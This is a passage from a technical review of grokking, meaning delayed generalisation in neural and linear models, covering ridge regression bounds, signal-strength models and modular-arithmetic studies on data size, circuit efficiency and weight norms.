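Only the bound on t₂ depends on λ, so the guaranteed delay again grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The formula for t₂ resembles that of Liu and colleagues, but √(c/κ) + ‖w*‖ replaces w_c, the norm they had to obtain from the test loss. Both terms come from the assumptions about the inputs and the target.

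For a numerical example, suppose the features are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1/m. Take n = 100, m = 1,000, λ = 0.0001, η = 1, ν² = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1 and both thresholds equal to 0.01. There is no known exact formula for μ at finite n and m, but the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices, puts it at about (1 − √(n/m))²/n = 0.004675. For these features, Xu and colleagues simplify the bounds to

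t₁ ≤ ln(14mν²/ε) / (2ημ) = 14.15/0.00935 ≈ 1,513

t₂ ≥ ln((m − n)ν²/(8mε)) / (2.02ηλ) = 2.42/0.000202 ≈ 11,980.

The model therefore fits its training data within roughly 1,500 steps and generalises poorly for at least about 12,000. Both bounds are cautious. In a direct calculation of the expected losses for this example, the model fits its training data at around 200 steps and its test loss falls to 0.01 at around 23,000.

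The initial weights affect the delay much more than the fitting time. Multiplying ν² by 10 adds about 250 steps to the bound on the fitting time, but about 11,400 to the bound on the time to generalise.

"Poor generalisation" here means only that the test loss is above the threshold. In the example, the test loss falls smoothly from about 0.9 after the fit to about 0.08 at step 12,000, without a flat stretch. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is typical of regression, and they get the familiar plateau by plotting a threshold accuracy instead of the loss.

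Xu and colleagues conclude from results like these that grokking comes from specific training conditions rather than an inherent failure of deep learning. Their formulas support this for ridge regression, since stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights shorten the delay. But the full theorem also requires conditions on how the inputs vary, the number of examples and the target.

### How much the model has learned by the end

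The numerical example does not meet all of the theorem's conditions. With b² = 1.5, the theorem requires a step size below about 0.67, and 100 examples are far too few for its guarantee of eventual generalisation. The separate results for fitting and poor generalisation have weaker conditions on the step size and still apply.

The final test loss is still below 0.01, but even a model that always predicts zero meets that threshold, with a test loss of ‖w*‖²/m = 0.001 in this example. With 100 examples and 1,000 weights, as in the earlier calculation from the lemma of Muscarnera and colleagues, the minimum-norm solution's test loss is only about 10% lower than the zero model's, even though the test loss falls about a thousandfold after the model fits the training data.

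This isn't specific to the chosen numbers. To derive the simplified bounds, Xu and colleagues assume that ε is larger than ‖w*‖²/m, and so larger than the test loss of the zero model. In the full theorem, ε is also larger than the zero model's test loss whenever the features vary equally in all directions. That loss is then at most b²‖w*‖²/m, and the sample-size condition and m > n together imply that ε exceeds this bound.

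The theorem can guarantee real learning when the features vary unequally. Suppose half of their total variance lies along a single direction, and the target depends only on that direction. The zero model can then have a test loss as high as b²‖w*‖²/2. With enough examples, ε can be far below this, so the trained model must learn from the data to reach a test loss of ε. The theorem's relevance to useful generalisation therefore depends on whether the target lies along directions in which the features vary a lot.

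Even then, the slow phase only removes what remains of the initial weights. Like Musat's two-weight model, the proof shows a delay without feature learning, but it doesn't show that the delays in modular arithmetic have the same cause.

### Evidence beyond linear models

Xu and colleagues also trained both layers of a two-layer ReLU network to output zero. The delay before it generalised depended on the weight decay, the initial weights and the other settings in qualitatively the same way as in ridge regression. This is some evidence that the formulas apply more widely, but a target of zero is especially easy because weight decay pushes the network's output towards zero.

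They could not prove the result for such a network, even with a zero target and only the hidden layer trained. The missing step is a proof that the first solution generalises poorly. Standard theory for wide networks shows that each hidden unit stays close to its initial weights during the fit, but many tiny changes can add up, so the network as a whole might still come close to the zero function early on.

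They also observed a delay with random Fourier features, which are cosine waves with random frequencies and phases. The target was a single wave of the same kind, and they trained on 100 examples with 5,000 features. They note that the delay appeared only after careful tuning, which suggests that many features and little weight decay do not reliably produce it on their own.

### Noisy and unrealisable targets

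The theorem requires that some setting of the weights reproduce the labels exactly. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a similar proof is possible for noisy labels or for targets the model cannot represent. They warn that, with their methods, choosing an arbitrarily small λ in these cases may prevent generalisation altogether.

The comparison between the penalised minimiser and w* shows where the difficulty comes from. If the labels contain noise with variance σ², then w* no longer fits the training data exactly, and its training loss is about σ²/2. The comparison then limits the squared norm of the minimiser only to about

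‖w*‖² + σ²/λ.

With σ = 0.1, λ = 0.00001 and ‖w*‖ = 1, this limit is 1,001 instead of 1. The number of examples required for uniform convergence grows with the square of the limit, so about a million times as many would be needed. Keeping the limit at 2 would require λ to be at least 0.01, but even without noise, the fitting proof requires λ to be at most about 0.0067 for a training loss of 0.01. So the small λ that produces a long delay also undermines the guarantee of good generalisation at the end.

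In the experiments, very small weight decay did not have this effect. With 100 noisy examples, 5,000 features, σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.00001, the model still generalised late, and changing the amount of noise barely changed the delay. The minimiser's actual norm may be far below the limit, or the noise it fits may do little harm on unseen inputs. Proving either would require more specific assumptions about how the inputs are distributed.

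## A model in which sample size and signal strength decide the outcome

In ridge regression, the slow process is the decay of what remains of the initial weights, and the model may have learned very little by the end. Gning and Dohmatob analysed a classification model in which the slow process is learning the one useful feature. Their formulas show explicitly how the delay depends on the data, through the number of examples, the number of noise features and the strength of the useful feature.

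### The data and the model

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input is εy, where ε is a small positive number called the signal strength. The other d inputs, written together as z, are standard normal noise, independent of each other and of the label. The sign of the first input always gives the label, so a perfect classifier exists however small ε is. Lowering ε only makes the first input smaller relative to the noise.

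The model outputs uvx₁ + w · z, where x₁ is the first input and u, v and w are the weights. The product uv imitates a two-layer network, in which a feature that starts small also grows slowly. Training minimises half the mean squared error on n examples plus the usual penalty (λ/2)(u² + v² + ‖w‖²). The sign of the output is the predicted class.

The quantity to follow is θ = εuv, the useful weight. On an example with label y, the output is θy + w · z, so the ideal solution has θ = 1 and w = 0. For a new example, the output times the label is normally distributed with mean θ and standard deviation ‖w‖. The prediction is correct when this product is positive, so

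test accuracy = Φ(θ/‖w‖),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 95% requires the useful weight to be at least 1.645 times the norm of the noise weights.

### Fast fitting of noise, slow growth of the useful weight

If u and v start equal, gradient flow gives

dw/dt = (1 − θ)a − Bw − λw

dθ/dt = 2ε(1 − θ − a · w)θ − 2λθ.

Here a is the average of yz over the training set, and B is the average of zzᵀ. With infinitely many examples, a would be zero, because the noise is unrelated to the labels. A finite training set always contains some chance correlations between the two, which the model can use to memorise.

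When ε and λ are small, θ barely moves while the noise weights w approach (1 − θ)ŵ, where ŵ is the setting that best fits the labels using noise alone. With d noise features and n examples, where d < n, the noise can fit on average a fraction d/n of the labels' squared length. The fraction it cannot fit, q, is about 1 − d/n.

Once the noise weights have settled, 1 − θ − a · w equals q(1 − θ), and the equation for the useful weight becomes

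dθ/dt = 2εqθ(1 − θ) − 2λθ.

This is logistic growth. The useful weight grows slowly at first because its growth rate is proportional to its size and the noise has already removed most of the error that would drive it. The natural unit of time is 1/(2εq). θ tends to 1 without weight decay and to 1 − β with it, where β = λ/(εq), or to zero if β is 1 or more.

To get the test accuracy, we also need the size of the noise weights. For large n and d, ‖ŵ‖² is about d/(n − d), so during the slow phase

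test accuracy ≈ Φ(θ / [(1 − θ)√(d/(n − d))]).

Gning and Dohmatob prove versions of these statements in the limit of large samples and weak signals. One theorem in their appendix, as printed, implies that the model almost never exceeds its early test accuracy, which would contradict their main result. The proof shows only that the model does not exceed that accuracy within any fixed time, which is all the main result needs.

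### A case with 400 examples and 360 noise features

In one of the cases they simulated, n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01. Then q = 0.1, the time unit is 1/(2 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 500, and ŵ has a norm of 3. For 95% test accuracy, θ/(1 − θ) must reach 1.645 × 3 = 4.93, so θ must reach about 0.83.

Suppose that θ starts at 0.1 and the noise weights start with norm 1. Test accuracy then starts at 54%. Under the limiting formula, training accuracy reaches about 99% by t = 10. Once the noise weights have settled, training accuracy is above 99.9%, but test accuracy has fallen to about 51.5% because the noise weights have grown to a norm of about 2.7.

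With λ = 0, the time to reach 95% test accuracy is

500 × ln[(0.83 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.17)] ≈ 1,900.

An initial useful weight θ₀ of 0.01 would raise this to about 3,100. In general, the delay grows with the logarithm of 1/θ₀. When Gning and Dohmatob varied θ₀, the measured times fell close to the predicted line.

With weight decay, the useful weight ends at 1 − β, so the model reaches the target only if β is below about 0.17, or λ below about 0.00017. With λ = 0.0001, it reaches the target, but not until about t = 2,540. With λ = 0.001, β is 1, so the useful weight decays to zero and test accuracy ends at chance.

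In this model, weight decay slows the growth of the useful weight, so stronger weight decay lengthens the delay, and too much prevents generalisation altogether. This is the opposite of ridge regression, where stronger weight decay shortens the delay. Whether raising λ lengthens or shortens the delay therefore depends on what the slow process is.

A stronger signal can reverse the outcome. If ε is 0.1 instead of 0.01, λ = 0.001 gives β = 0.1, and the formula predicts 95% accuracy at about t = 250. The model also generalises with this stronger signal in Gning and Dohmatob's simulations. The labels are equally predictable in both cases, and the optimiser, weight decay and sample size are the same. Only the scale of one input differs, so multiplying that input by 10 could remove most of the delay.

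Only the number of examples varies in the table, with d = 360, ε = 0.01 and θ₀ = 0.1. The values come from the formulas above and from Gning and Dohmatob's formula for training accuracy after the noise weights have settled.

| Examples n | Early training accuracy | Useful weight needed for 95% test accuracy | Time to 95% with λ = 0 | Largest λ that allows 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 | almost 100% | 0.87 | 3,930 | 0.00007 |
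| 400 | above 99.9% | 0.83 | 1,900 | 0.00017 |
| 720 | 89% | 0.62 | 270 | 0.0019 |
| 3,600 | 76% | 0.35 | 89 | 0.0058 |

With 720 training examples instead of 400, the model generalises about seven times as fast. It also fits much less of the training data early on, because the noise features can no longer account for most of the labels. With 3,600 examples, generalisation is not delayed in the usual sense, because the model does not fit its training data well until it has started to learn the useful feature.

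These numbers are approximate. For n = 400 and d = 360, q varies between random training sets by about 21% of its mean, and the time unit varies with it. The two time scales are also closer together than the theory assumes. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the slowest noise direction settles at a rate of about 0.0026, which takes about 380 units of time, not much less than 500. The simulated times still agreed with the predictions, which suggests that the formula is fairly robust to this.

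### More noise features than examples

If d is larger than n, the noise features can fit any labels exactly, so q is zero without weight decay. Once the model has fitted its training set, no error remains to change the useful weight θ, which stays roughly where it started. With weight decay, the equation reduces to dθ/dt = −2λθ, so θ slowly decays to zero and test accuracy ends at 50%.

The reason is that the noise-only fit has a much smaller norm. With n = 400, d = 600 and ε = 0.01, the model needs uv = 100 to get θ = 1, so u² + v² is at least 200. The best noise-only fit has a squared norm of about n/(d − n) = 2. Reducing the norm therefore moves the model away from the solution that classifies every possible input correctly. The exact formula for the minimum allows an exception when d exceeds n by less than about εn, which is only about four features for these values of n and ε.

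A model that started with θ = 0.9 would show misgrokking. With initial noise weights of norm 1, its test accuracy would be about 93% after it fitted its training data, and weight decay would then reduce this to chance. An initial weight that large is contrived, and from a small one the model would stay near chance. But in both cases the slow phase is the one in the two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues, where the norm falls while the model still fits its training data. Premise 3 is false in both cases because the useful feature is too weak and the examples are too few.

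### An extra delay close to the threshold

This model's interpolation threshold is d = n, where there are just enough noise features to fit any labels exactly. Test error often peaks at such a threshold. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the standard case, in which test error peaks when a model has as many parameters as training examples and falls again beyond that. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the peak comes from the noise weights, whose norm √(d/(n − d)) grows without limit as d approaches n from below.

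This creates a delay after the model has learned most of the useful feature. With n = 400 and d = 395, the noise weights have a norm of about 8.9 when they alone fit the labels. When the useful weight θ reaches 0.5, their norm is still about 4.4, and test accuracy is only about 54%. Accuracy reaches 95% when θ is about 0.94. Starting from 0.1, θ takes 2.2 time units to reach 0.5 and 4.9 to reach 0.94, so more than half of the wait comes after θ is halfway to its final value.

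Gning and Dohmatob show that, close to the threshold, this extra delay is about ½ ln(1/q) time units, and the time unit itself grows as 1/q. Their proof requires ε to be much smaller than q², so the signal must be extremely weak. It also requires n − d to be large. With only five more examples than noise features, q varies by more than 60% of its mean between training sets, so the formula gives little more than the typical scale of the delay.

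Weight decay is also more harmful near the threshold. It leaves θ slightly below 1, and the large noise norm magnifies this shortfall. In the limit, the useful weight can tend to 1 while test accuracy never reaches the target. For example, if the noise weights end with a norm of 1, test accuracy ends at Φ(1), or 84%. Predicting a network's accuracy would therefore require measuring what it learned from noise as well as whether it learned the right feature.

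In a related result, *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports that adding spurious dimensions to the inputs could increase the gap between fitting and generalising, even though the underlying rule stayed the same. The paper also reports delayed generalisation in linear models and Gaussian processes, which are not neural networks.

### The slow phase is still fitting the training data

When d is below n, noise alone cannot fit the training labels exactly. With λ = 0, the training loss during the slow phase is about ½q(1 − θ)², so it reaches zero only when the useful weight reaches 1. With 400 examples, the training loss falls from about 0.9 to 0.04 as the noise weights settle, and to about 0.0014 by the time test accuracy reaches 95%. The model classifies almost all its training examples correctly throughout this period, but it is not moving between exact fits.

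The test loss during the same phase is about ½(1 − θ)²/q, which is 1/q² = 100 times the training loss, so the two fall by the same factor. The length of the delay therefore depends on how one defines fitting, as in the earlier regression examples without weight decay. If fitting means 99% training accuracy, the model fits at about t = 10 and generalises at 1,900. If it means a training loss below 0.01, the model fits only at about t = 1,200.

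The two-phase theorem applies to this model when d is below n. The solutions with zero training loss have w = 0 and uv = 1/ε. They form a smooth curve, and every point on it gives the same predictions. The theorem's slow phase only makes u and v more equal, and it changes nothing if they start equal. All of the delayed generalisation occurs in the phase that the theorem treats as fast, although that phase is not very fast here.

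The model is consistent with the theorem, which implies that the useful weight ends near 1 as λ goes to zero with the data fixed. But this limit can be misleading, because how small λ must be depends on the signal strength and the sample size. Boursier and colleagues used λ = 0.001 in their matrix experiment, where it was small enough for the two phases to separate. In the case with 400 examples, the same value sends the useful weight to zero, because λ has to be small compared with εq, which is also 0.001.

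Gning and Dohmatob acknowledge that the model has an important limitation because the useful feature is already one of its inputs, so training only has to amplify it. Networks that learn sparse parity or modular arithmetic must first construct the feature, and the model does not describe how long that takes.

### An accuracy threshold on a smooth loss

A simpler model, in which no particular feature is the useful one, gives a similar lag. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied linear regression on n examples with d independent standard normal inputs. The labels come from a teacher, which is another linear model with random weights. The training loss is DᵀBD, where D is the difference between the trained model's weight vector and the teacher's, and B is again the average of the products of the training inputs. The test loss is ‖D‖², because the inputs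 are uncorrelated in the population.

Without weight decay, the lag has the same cause as in the earlier regression example with two directions. The components of D along which the training inputs vary little shrink slowly and barely affect the training loss, but they count fully in the test loss. If d is below n, both losses eventually go to zero. At late times, the ratio of test loss to training loss is about

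1/(1 − √(d/n))².

For d/n = 0.9, this is about 380. With infinitely many examples, B would be the identity matrix and the two losses would be equal.

Levi and colleagues measured accuracy as Liu and colleagues did, with a cutoff c on the squared error of each output. Accuracy is then erf(√(c/2L)), where L is the loss and erf is the error function, and it reaches 95% when L falls to c/4. At d/n = 0.9, test accuracy is only about 8% when training accuracy reaches 95%, if the late-time ratio already holds. The test loss then keeps falling smoothly until it also passes c/4. For very small cutoffs, the delay in steps is

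ln[1/(1 − √(d/n))] / [2η(1 − √(d/n))²],

where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, this gives about 41 steps at d/n = 0.1, 716 at 0.5 and 56,000 at 0.9.

Levi and colleagues conclude that the late jump is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy" and does not reflect a change from memorising to understanding. Their results for models with several outputs support this. With enough outputs, training and test accuracy both approach 100% soon after training starts, so the delay disappears, even though the losses follow the same kind of curve.

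They are right that the jump is an artefact, since nothing special happens to the weights when the loss passes the cutoff. But the lag is real, because the test loss is hundreds of times larger than the training loss. That factor comes from estimating the input distribution with too few examples. The sampling assumption determines B, and gradient flow then determines how quickly each component shrinks.

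If d is greater than n, the training inputs do not vary in some directions, so without weight decay the test loss stays at 1 − n/d of its initial value. As in ridge regression, weight decay removes only what remains of the initial weights. When the student and teacher start with weights of the same typical size, this only halves the remaining test loss. For instance, when d = 2n, the test loss falls from half its initial value to a quarter.

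### When noise can almost separate the classes

The same group found a more extreme delay in classification with cross-entropy, a setting the two-phase theorem does not cover. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, used nearly the same data as Gning and Dohmatob, with one input that determines the label and d noise inputs. Their model is linear in its weights and has no weight decay.

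If one flips the sign of every input whose label is −1, all examples have the same label and the useful input becomes a constant. The weight on this constant, b, then plays the same role as θ. Test accuracy is Φ(b/(σ‖S‖)), where S are the noise weights and σ is the size of the noise relative to the signal, which would be 1/ε in Gning and Dohmatob's notation. (Beck and colleagues use the opposite sign for b.)

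The outcome depends on whether the noise alone is enough to classify the whole training set correctly. If it is, b and ‖S‖ both grow like the logarithm of time, their ratio converges, and test accuracy stays below 100%. If it is not, S converges to a finite vector while b keeps growing, and test accuracy tends to 100%.

Wendel's 1962 theorem gives the probability that noise features alone can classify every training example correctly. With d noise features and n examples, this probability jumps from zero to one at d/n = ½ in large samples. For 400 examples, it rises from about 2% at 180 noise features to about 98% at 220. The threshold is lower than in regression, where it is d = n, because the predictions only need the right signs, not the exact label values.

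Just below the threshold, noise can almost separate the classes. The noise weights then converge to a finite but very large vector, and they do so quickly if σ is large. Since b grows only logarithmically, it can take an extremely long time to outgrow them. The test loss first rises as the noise weights grow, then falls much later.

Beck and colleagues calculated the delay in a simplified version with one noise input and two training points, chosen to imitate the extreme points of a larger training set. When d/n is close to the threshold and σ is large, the test loss takes about 2·exp[½ ln²(1 − 2d/n)] times as long as the training loss to fall to a given small value. This factor is about 28 at d/n = 0.45 and about 80,000 at 0.495. The delay requires both a ratio close to ½ and strong noise, so sample size and signal strength matter together, as they do in Gning and Dohmatob's model.

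In the full model, test accuracy rises from the start under ordinary gradient descent instead of staying at chance. When Beck and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with d/n = 0.495, they got the more familiar long plateau at 50%. They consider the difference superficial, because Adam mainly makes the noise weights grow faster.

They also conjecture that delayed generalisation in general is closely related to critical points like this one, where a small change in the data changes the final solution. They point out that Power and colleagues saw the longest delays when the training set was close to the smallest that worked. This fits the conjecture, but a long delay can also occur far from a threshold. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, d/n can be fixed at 0.5, far from the threshold at 1, and lowering ε can still make the delay arbitrarily long. With ε = 0.0001 and θ₀ = 0.1, 95% accuracy takes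 about 27,000 units of time. The noise alone would give an early training accuracy of only 89% here, so a very good early fit does seem to require a higher d/n.

*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) gives another example in which the classes have a fixed gap between them. The best boundary passes through the origin, but the model also learns a bias that can shift the boundary. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient. If one class contributes more to the gradient than the other, the bias moves away from zero and test accuracy can fall. Accuracy recovers because the other weights keep growing while the bias stays bounded, so the bias shifts the boundary less and less. Recovery is slow because these weights grow only logarithmically with time. The length of the delay depends on which examples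 happen to lie near the boundary, so two training sets with the same n, d and gap can have very different delays.

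## Arithmetic tasks: how the amount and structure of the data matter

In the linear models, theorists chose the data, and their choice determined whether premises 2 and 3 held. Power and colleagues first saw the delay in modular arithmetic tables, where it is less obvious why the first fit should be poor and a later one better. Most later work on this question uses addition modulo a prime p, which has p² input pairs.

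Lyu and colleagues reproduced the delay in 2023 with a two-layer ReLU network of 1,024 hidden units. They trained it on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, using full-batch gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss with a step size of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy then jumped to 100% by roughly ten million steps. One unit of slow time, 1/(ηλ), is five million steps here, so the jump came within about two units.

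Multiplying the initial weights by up to 100 delayed the jump. Stronger weight decay brought it forward, until the decay was too strong for the network to keep fitting the training data. Both effects are in the direction the theorem predicts, although it does not cover ReLU networks.

All these runs used the same table and the same share of pairs, so they show what changes the timing of the jump in test accuracy but not why the jump happens. According to Lyu and colleagues, the network first behaves like a kernel solution and later like a solution with a small norm or a large margin. To explain the jump, one still has to show that the first solution generalises poorly on addition and the second generalises well.

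### Why the first fit fails

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses both parts of this problem. Its argument about the kernel regime starts from a symmetry. The network receives each number as a list of p entries, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so nothing in the input shows that 5 is next to 6. Randomly renaming the numbers, separately for the first input, the second input and the answer, produces a table that no longer looks like addition, but a network that starts from random weights learns it as well as the original on average.

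A kernel method predicts with a linear combination of n fixed functions, one for each training example, and the labels affect only the coefficients. Because of the symmetry, a kernel method that did well on addition would have to do equally well on all the renamed tables. But combinations of n functions form a space of at most n dimensions, which is too small to approximate so many different tables. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that unless n is at least some constant fraction of p², the expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always predicts zero.

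They also prove, for a regression version of the task, that the kernel solution of a wide enough network can fit any consistent training labels exactly. So, as premise 2 requires, the network can fit the training data perfectly early on even when its error on unseen pairs has to be large.

The proof assumes that training pairs are sampled uniformly from the table and that the inputs do not encode the order of the numbers. Representing each number as an angle on a circle would break the symmetry the proof relies on. The theorem also shows only that some constant fraction of the pairs is too few, so it does not establish that 40% is. A large squared error does not always mean wrong answers, since the largest output could still be the right one. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether one can prove a similar bound for classification errors.

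Their experiments partly fill this gap. The network's features barely changed before it fitted its training data, then changed drastically. When the initial weights were small enough that the features had to change before the network could fit anything, the difference between training and test accuracy disappeared.

### Why a small norm helps with addition

For premise 3, Mohamadi and colleagues measured network size by the largest absolute weight instead of the Euclidean norm, because earlier theory links the AdamW optimiser to solutions whose largest absolute weight is small. In the regression version of the task, the input is one of p³ triples (a, b, c), and the network has to detect whether a + b equals c modulo p.

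They first constructed a network by hand that does this perfectly. It uses cosine waves and has 8p hidden units, and no weight is larger than 1, however large p is. Any training set can therefore be fitted exactly with weights no larger than 1. They then proved that every exact fit whose largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible has a low test error, once the number of training triples is well above p² (ignoring logarithmic factors). That is about 1/p of all triples, whereas a kernel method needs a constant fraction.

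The argument has the same structure as Xu and colleagues' proof for ridge regression, except that it uses the hand-built network instead of assuming that the true weights have a small norm. Such a network exists because addition modulo p is periodic. A table of random answers has no such pattern, and presumably no comparably small network fits it.

For classification, the number of pairs in their bound grows like p^(5/3), out of p² possible pairs. Without constant and logarithmic factors, this would be about 2,000 of the 9,409 pairs for p = 97, so the advantage over kernel methods may be modest at that size. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that, for the learning algorithms it covers, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to p.

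These results do not fully connect to the theorems on weight decay. Lyu and colleagues and Boursier and colleagues studied a slow fall in the Euclidean norm, whereas the guarantee for addition is about the largest weight. The evidence that gradient descent finds a solution covered by this guarantee is also experimental.

### A critical number of examples

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues gave a less formal account that leads to sharper predictions. They use "circuit" for a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. Cross-entropy favours larger logits and weight decay favours smaller weights, so training should gradually shift the network from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one.

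A circuit that memorises has to store something new for each training example, so the norm it needs grows with the dataset. A circuit that implements the rule already gives the right answer on new examples, so its norm need not grow. Memorising should therefore need a smaller norm than the rule when the dataset is very small, but a larger one beyond some critical dataset size, where weight decay then favours the rule. If the network also learns the rule more slowly than it memorises, it generalises late.

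On this account, premise 3 is true above the critical size and false below it. The critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because it depends only on which circuit is more efficient.

Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs. They compared the parameter norm that memorising and generalising networks needed to produce logits of a given size. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on completely random labels. To get networks that used the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric functions in the known solution. The memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the norm of the generalising networks did not depend on the dataset. Individual runs varied a lot, and some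 memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the generalising ones.

The second test was ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table, then continued training them on only a subset of it. The networks kept their accuracy on the remaining pairs if the subset was large enough, but below a certain size, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The change was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as they had predicted. They found similar results on many other tasks.

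This is unusually direct evidence that premise 3 depends on the number of examples, because the networks' weights already implemented the rule when the second stage began.

They also looked for networks in which the two circuits were about equally efficient. They ran ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12 to 16% of the table. In at least six of the 200 runs, test accuracy rose late and ended at only a middling level, which they call semi-grokking. Many other runs spent millions of epochs at middling accuracy before generalising fully.

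Varma and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in their account. It relies on weight decay, but the delay also occurs without it, and they suggest that some other bias of gradient descent then plays the same role. The account also does not explain why the network learns the rule more slowly, and this slowness produces the delay.

Later studies agree that there is a threshold but disagree on where it lies. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports one in networks with about 12,000 parameters and identifies it with the critical dataset size. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) put it at about 25% of the pairs and say generalisation is impossible below that. But they trained for at most 30,000 iterations, and Varma and colleagues saw full generalisation from 12 to 16% of the pairs after far longer training. Near the threshold, a run that would generalise very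 late looks the same as one that never will, so the 25% figure probably reflects how long the networks were trained as well as the data.

Singh and colleagues also got networks to generalise below their threshold by distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's output probabilities as well as the correct labels. The teacher had learned addition or subtraction modulo 113, and the student learned the same operation modulo 107. With 20% of the pairs, the student generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its weight norm rose. They take this as evidence that weight decay does not cause grokking. But in their runs without a teacher, using 30% of the pairs, the network generalised within 15,000 iterations only with weight decay. The experiment does show that fewer examples are needed when training provides information about the target in some other way.

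### When learning the rule is faster than memorising

Premise 2 can also fail on modular arithmetic, because a small network may learn the rule before it could have memorised the examples. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured the speed of generalisation and of memorisation in small transformers of different sizes. They counted the epochs each model needed to generalise on division modulo p from half of the pairs, and the epochs it needed to fit the same amount of data with random labels.

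The networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. The time to memorise random labels depended mostly on f, the share of this capacity that the labels would fill, and was about 12.07·e^(11.11f) epochs. Labels that fill a tenth of the capacity would therefore take about 37 epochs, and labels that fill half of it about 3,100. Small networks thus memorised slowly, and they generalised with no delay even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise everything. Consistent delays began at roughly the network size where memorising became faster than generalising, though with a systematic offset.

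A larger prime means more examples, which also makes memorising slower. Song and Ye fitted formulas to results for primes up to 139 and predicted that beyond about 168, no network size would show a delay in every run. The prediction held qualitatively, as none of the sizes they tried at 197 and 199 showed a delay in every run. They acknowledge that their measure of generalisation speed is imperfect because a network may do some memorising while it learns the rule.

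Evidence from language models suggests that the amount of data plays a similar role there, but it is less informative about delay. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports a critical amount of data beyond which language models shift gradually from memorising to generalising. This amount grows with model size, as one would expect if larger models memorise more easily. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) confirms that they do for modular addition, where larger networks memorised more of a table of 12,769 random labels.

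Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of increasing size. Models in the GPT family memorised up to about 3.6 bits per parameter. When the dataset was too large for this capacity, they memorised less about individual examples and began to generalise. Morris and colleagues call this change "grokking", but it occurs as the dataset grows and need not come late in a training run. Networks can also generalise without reaching their capacity, as Song and Ye's small networks did.

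### Whether a particular weight norm matters

Liu and colleagues placed good solutions within a certain range of weight norms. To find this range, they fixed the norm, minimised the training loss over all weight settings with that norm, and measured the test loss of the result. Plotted against the norm, the training loss looks like an L, because it is high for very small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss looks like a U, because it rises again at large norms, where a network can fit its training data and still predict badly.

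The shape of these curves depends on the data. On MNIST's handwritten digits, a larger training set widened the range of norms that gave a low test error, and it shortened or removed the delay. With too few examples, no norm gave a low test error. To produce a clear delay, Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 digits to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. On film reviews, the full dataset gave training and test errors of similar shape, which rules out a delay of this kind.

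For addition, they attribute the delay at ordinary initial weights to how the network represents the numbers. With random representations, the rest of the network has to learn on the order of p² separate cases, but it has to learn only about p if the representations lie in order along a line. Ordered representations therefore need a smaller norm, and an initial norm that suits random ones is too large for them. The good range of norms depends on the target, because putting the numbers in order helps with addition but would not help with a random table.

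Lyu and colleagues object that rescaling the weights of a homogeneous network leaves its classifications unchanged. This objection is weaker for squared error, which Liu and colleagues used on the digits, because the outputs then have to match fixed values. Halving every weight of a two-layer ReLU network without biases divides its outputs by four, so they no longer match those values. For classification with cross-entropy, the curves must reflect which solution training finds at each norm.

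In the preprint *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by intervention. The same group proposed the law for the length of the delay. In ordinary training with weight decay on addition modulo 59, their network generalised at almost the same norm, between 54.8 and 56.4, whether it saw 30% or 65% of the pairs. That fits Varma and colleagues' claim that the norm of the rule does not depend on the number of examples. But the norm at which the network generalised fell from about 63 to 49 as they raised the weight decay from 0.3 to 3, so the task alone does not determine it.

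They then held the norm at a chosen value throughout training by rescaling the weights after every step. The network generalised at every norm between 85% and 115% of its usual value. Raising the held norm by 10% of its usual value roughly doubled the time the network took to generalise. Rescaling the weights only once, partway through training, had little effect because the norm soon returned to its usual course.

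So the norm affects when these networks generalise, but they don't need to reach a particular norm to do so. This also weakens premise 3 as an account of modular addition, since networks generalised even though their norm could not fall. The norm's effect changed when the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales activations so that the size of the weights no longer determines the size of the output. The effect carried over only partly to sparse parity.

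Other recent evidence is divided on whether networks generalise at a threshold norm. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) supports a threshold, because five networks of the same width generalised at similar norms, with a spread of about 15%. Truong and colleagues point out that this comparison used one run per configuration and did not manipulate the norm. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists counterexamples, including a 2024 report by Golechha that networks generalised late on digits while their norm rose. Large initial weights are not essential to the delay, because *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, by Notsawo and colleagues, reports delays without them when the weights' absolute values or singular values were penalised.

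### Training on wrong labels

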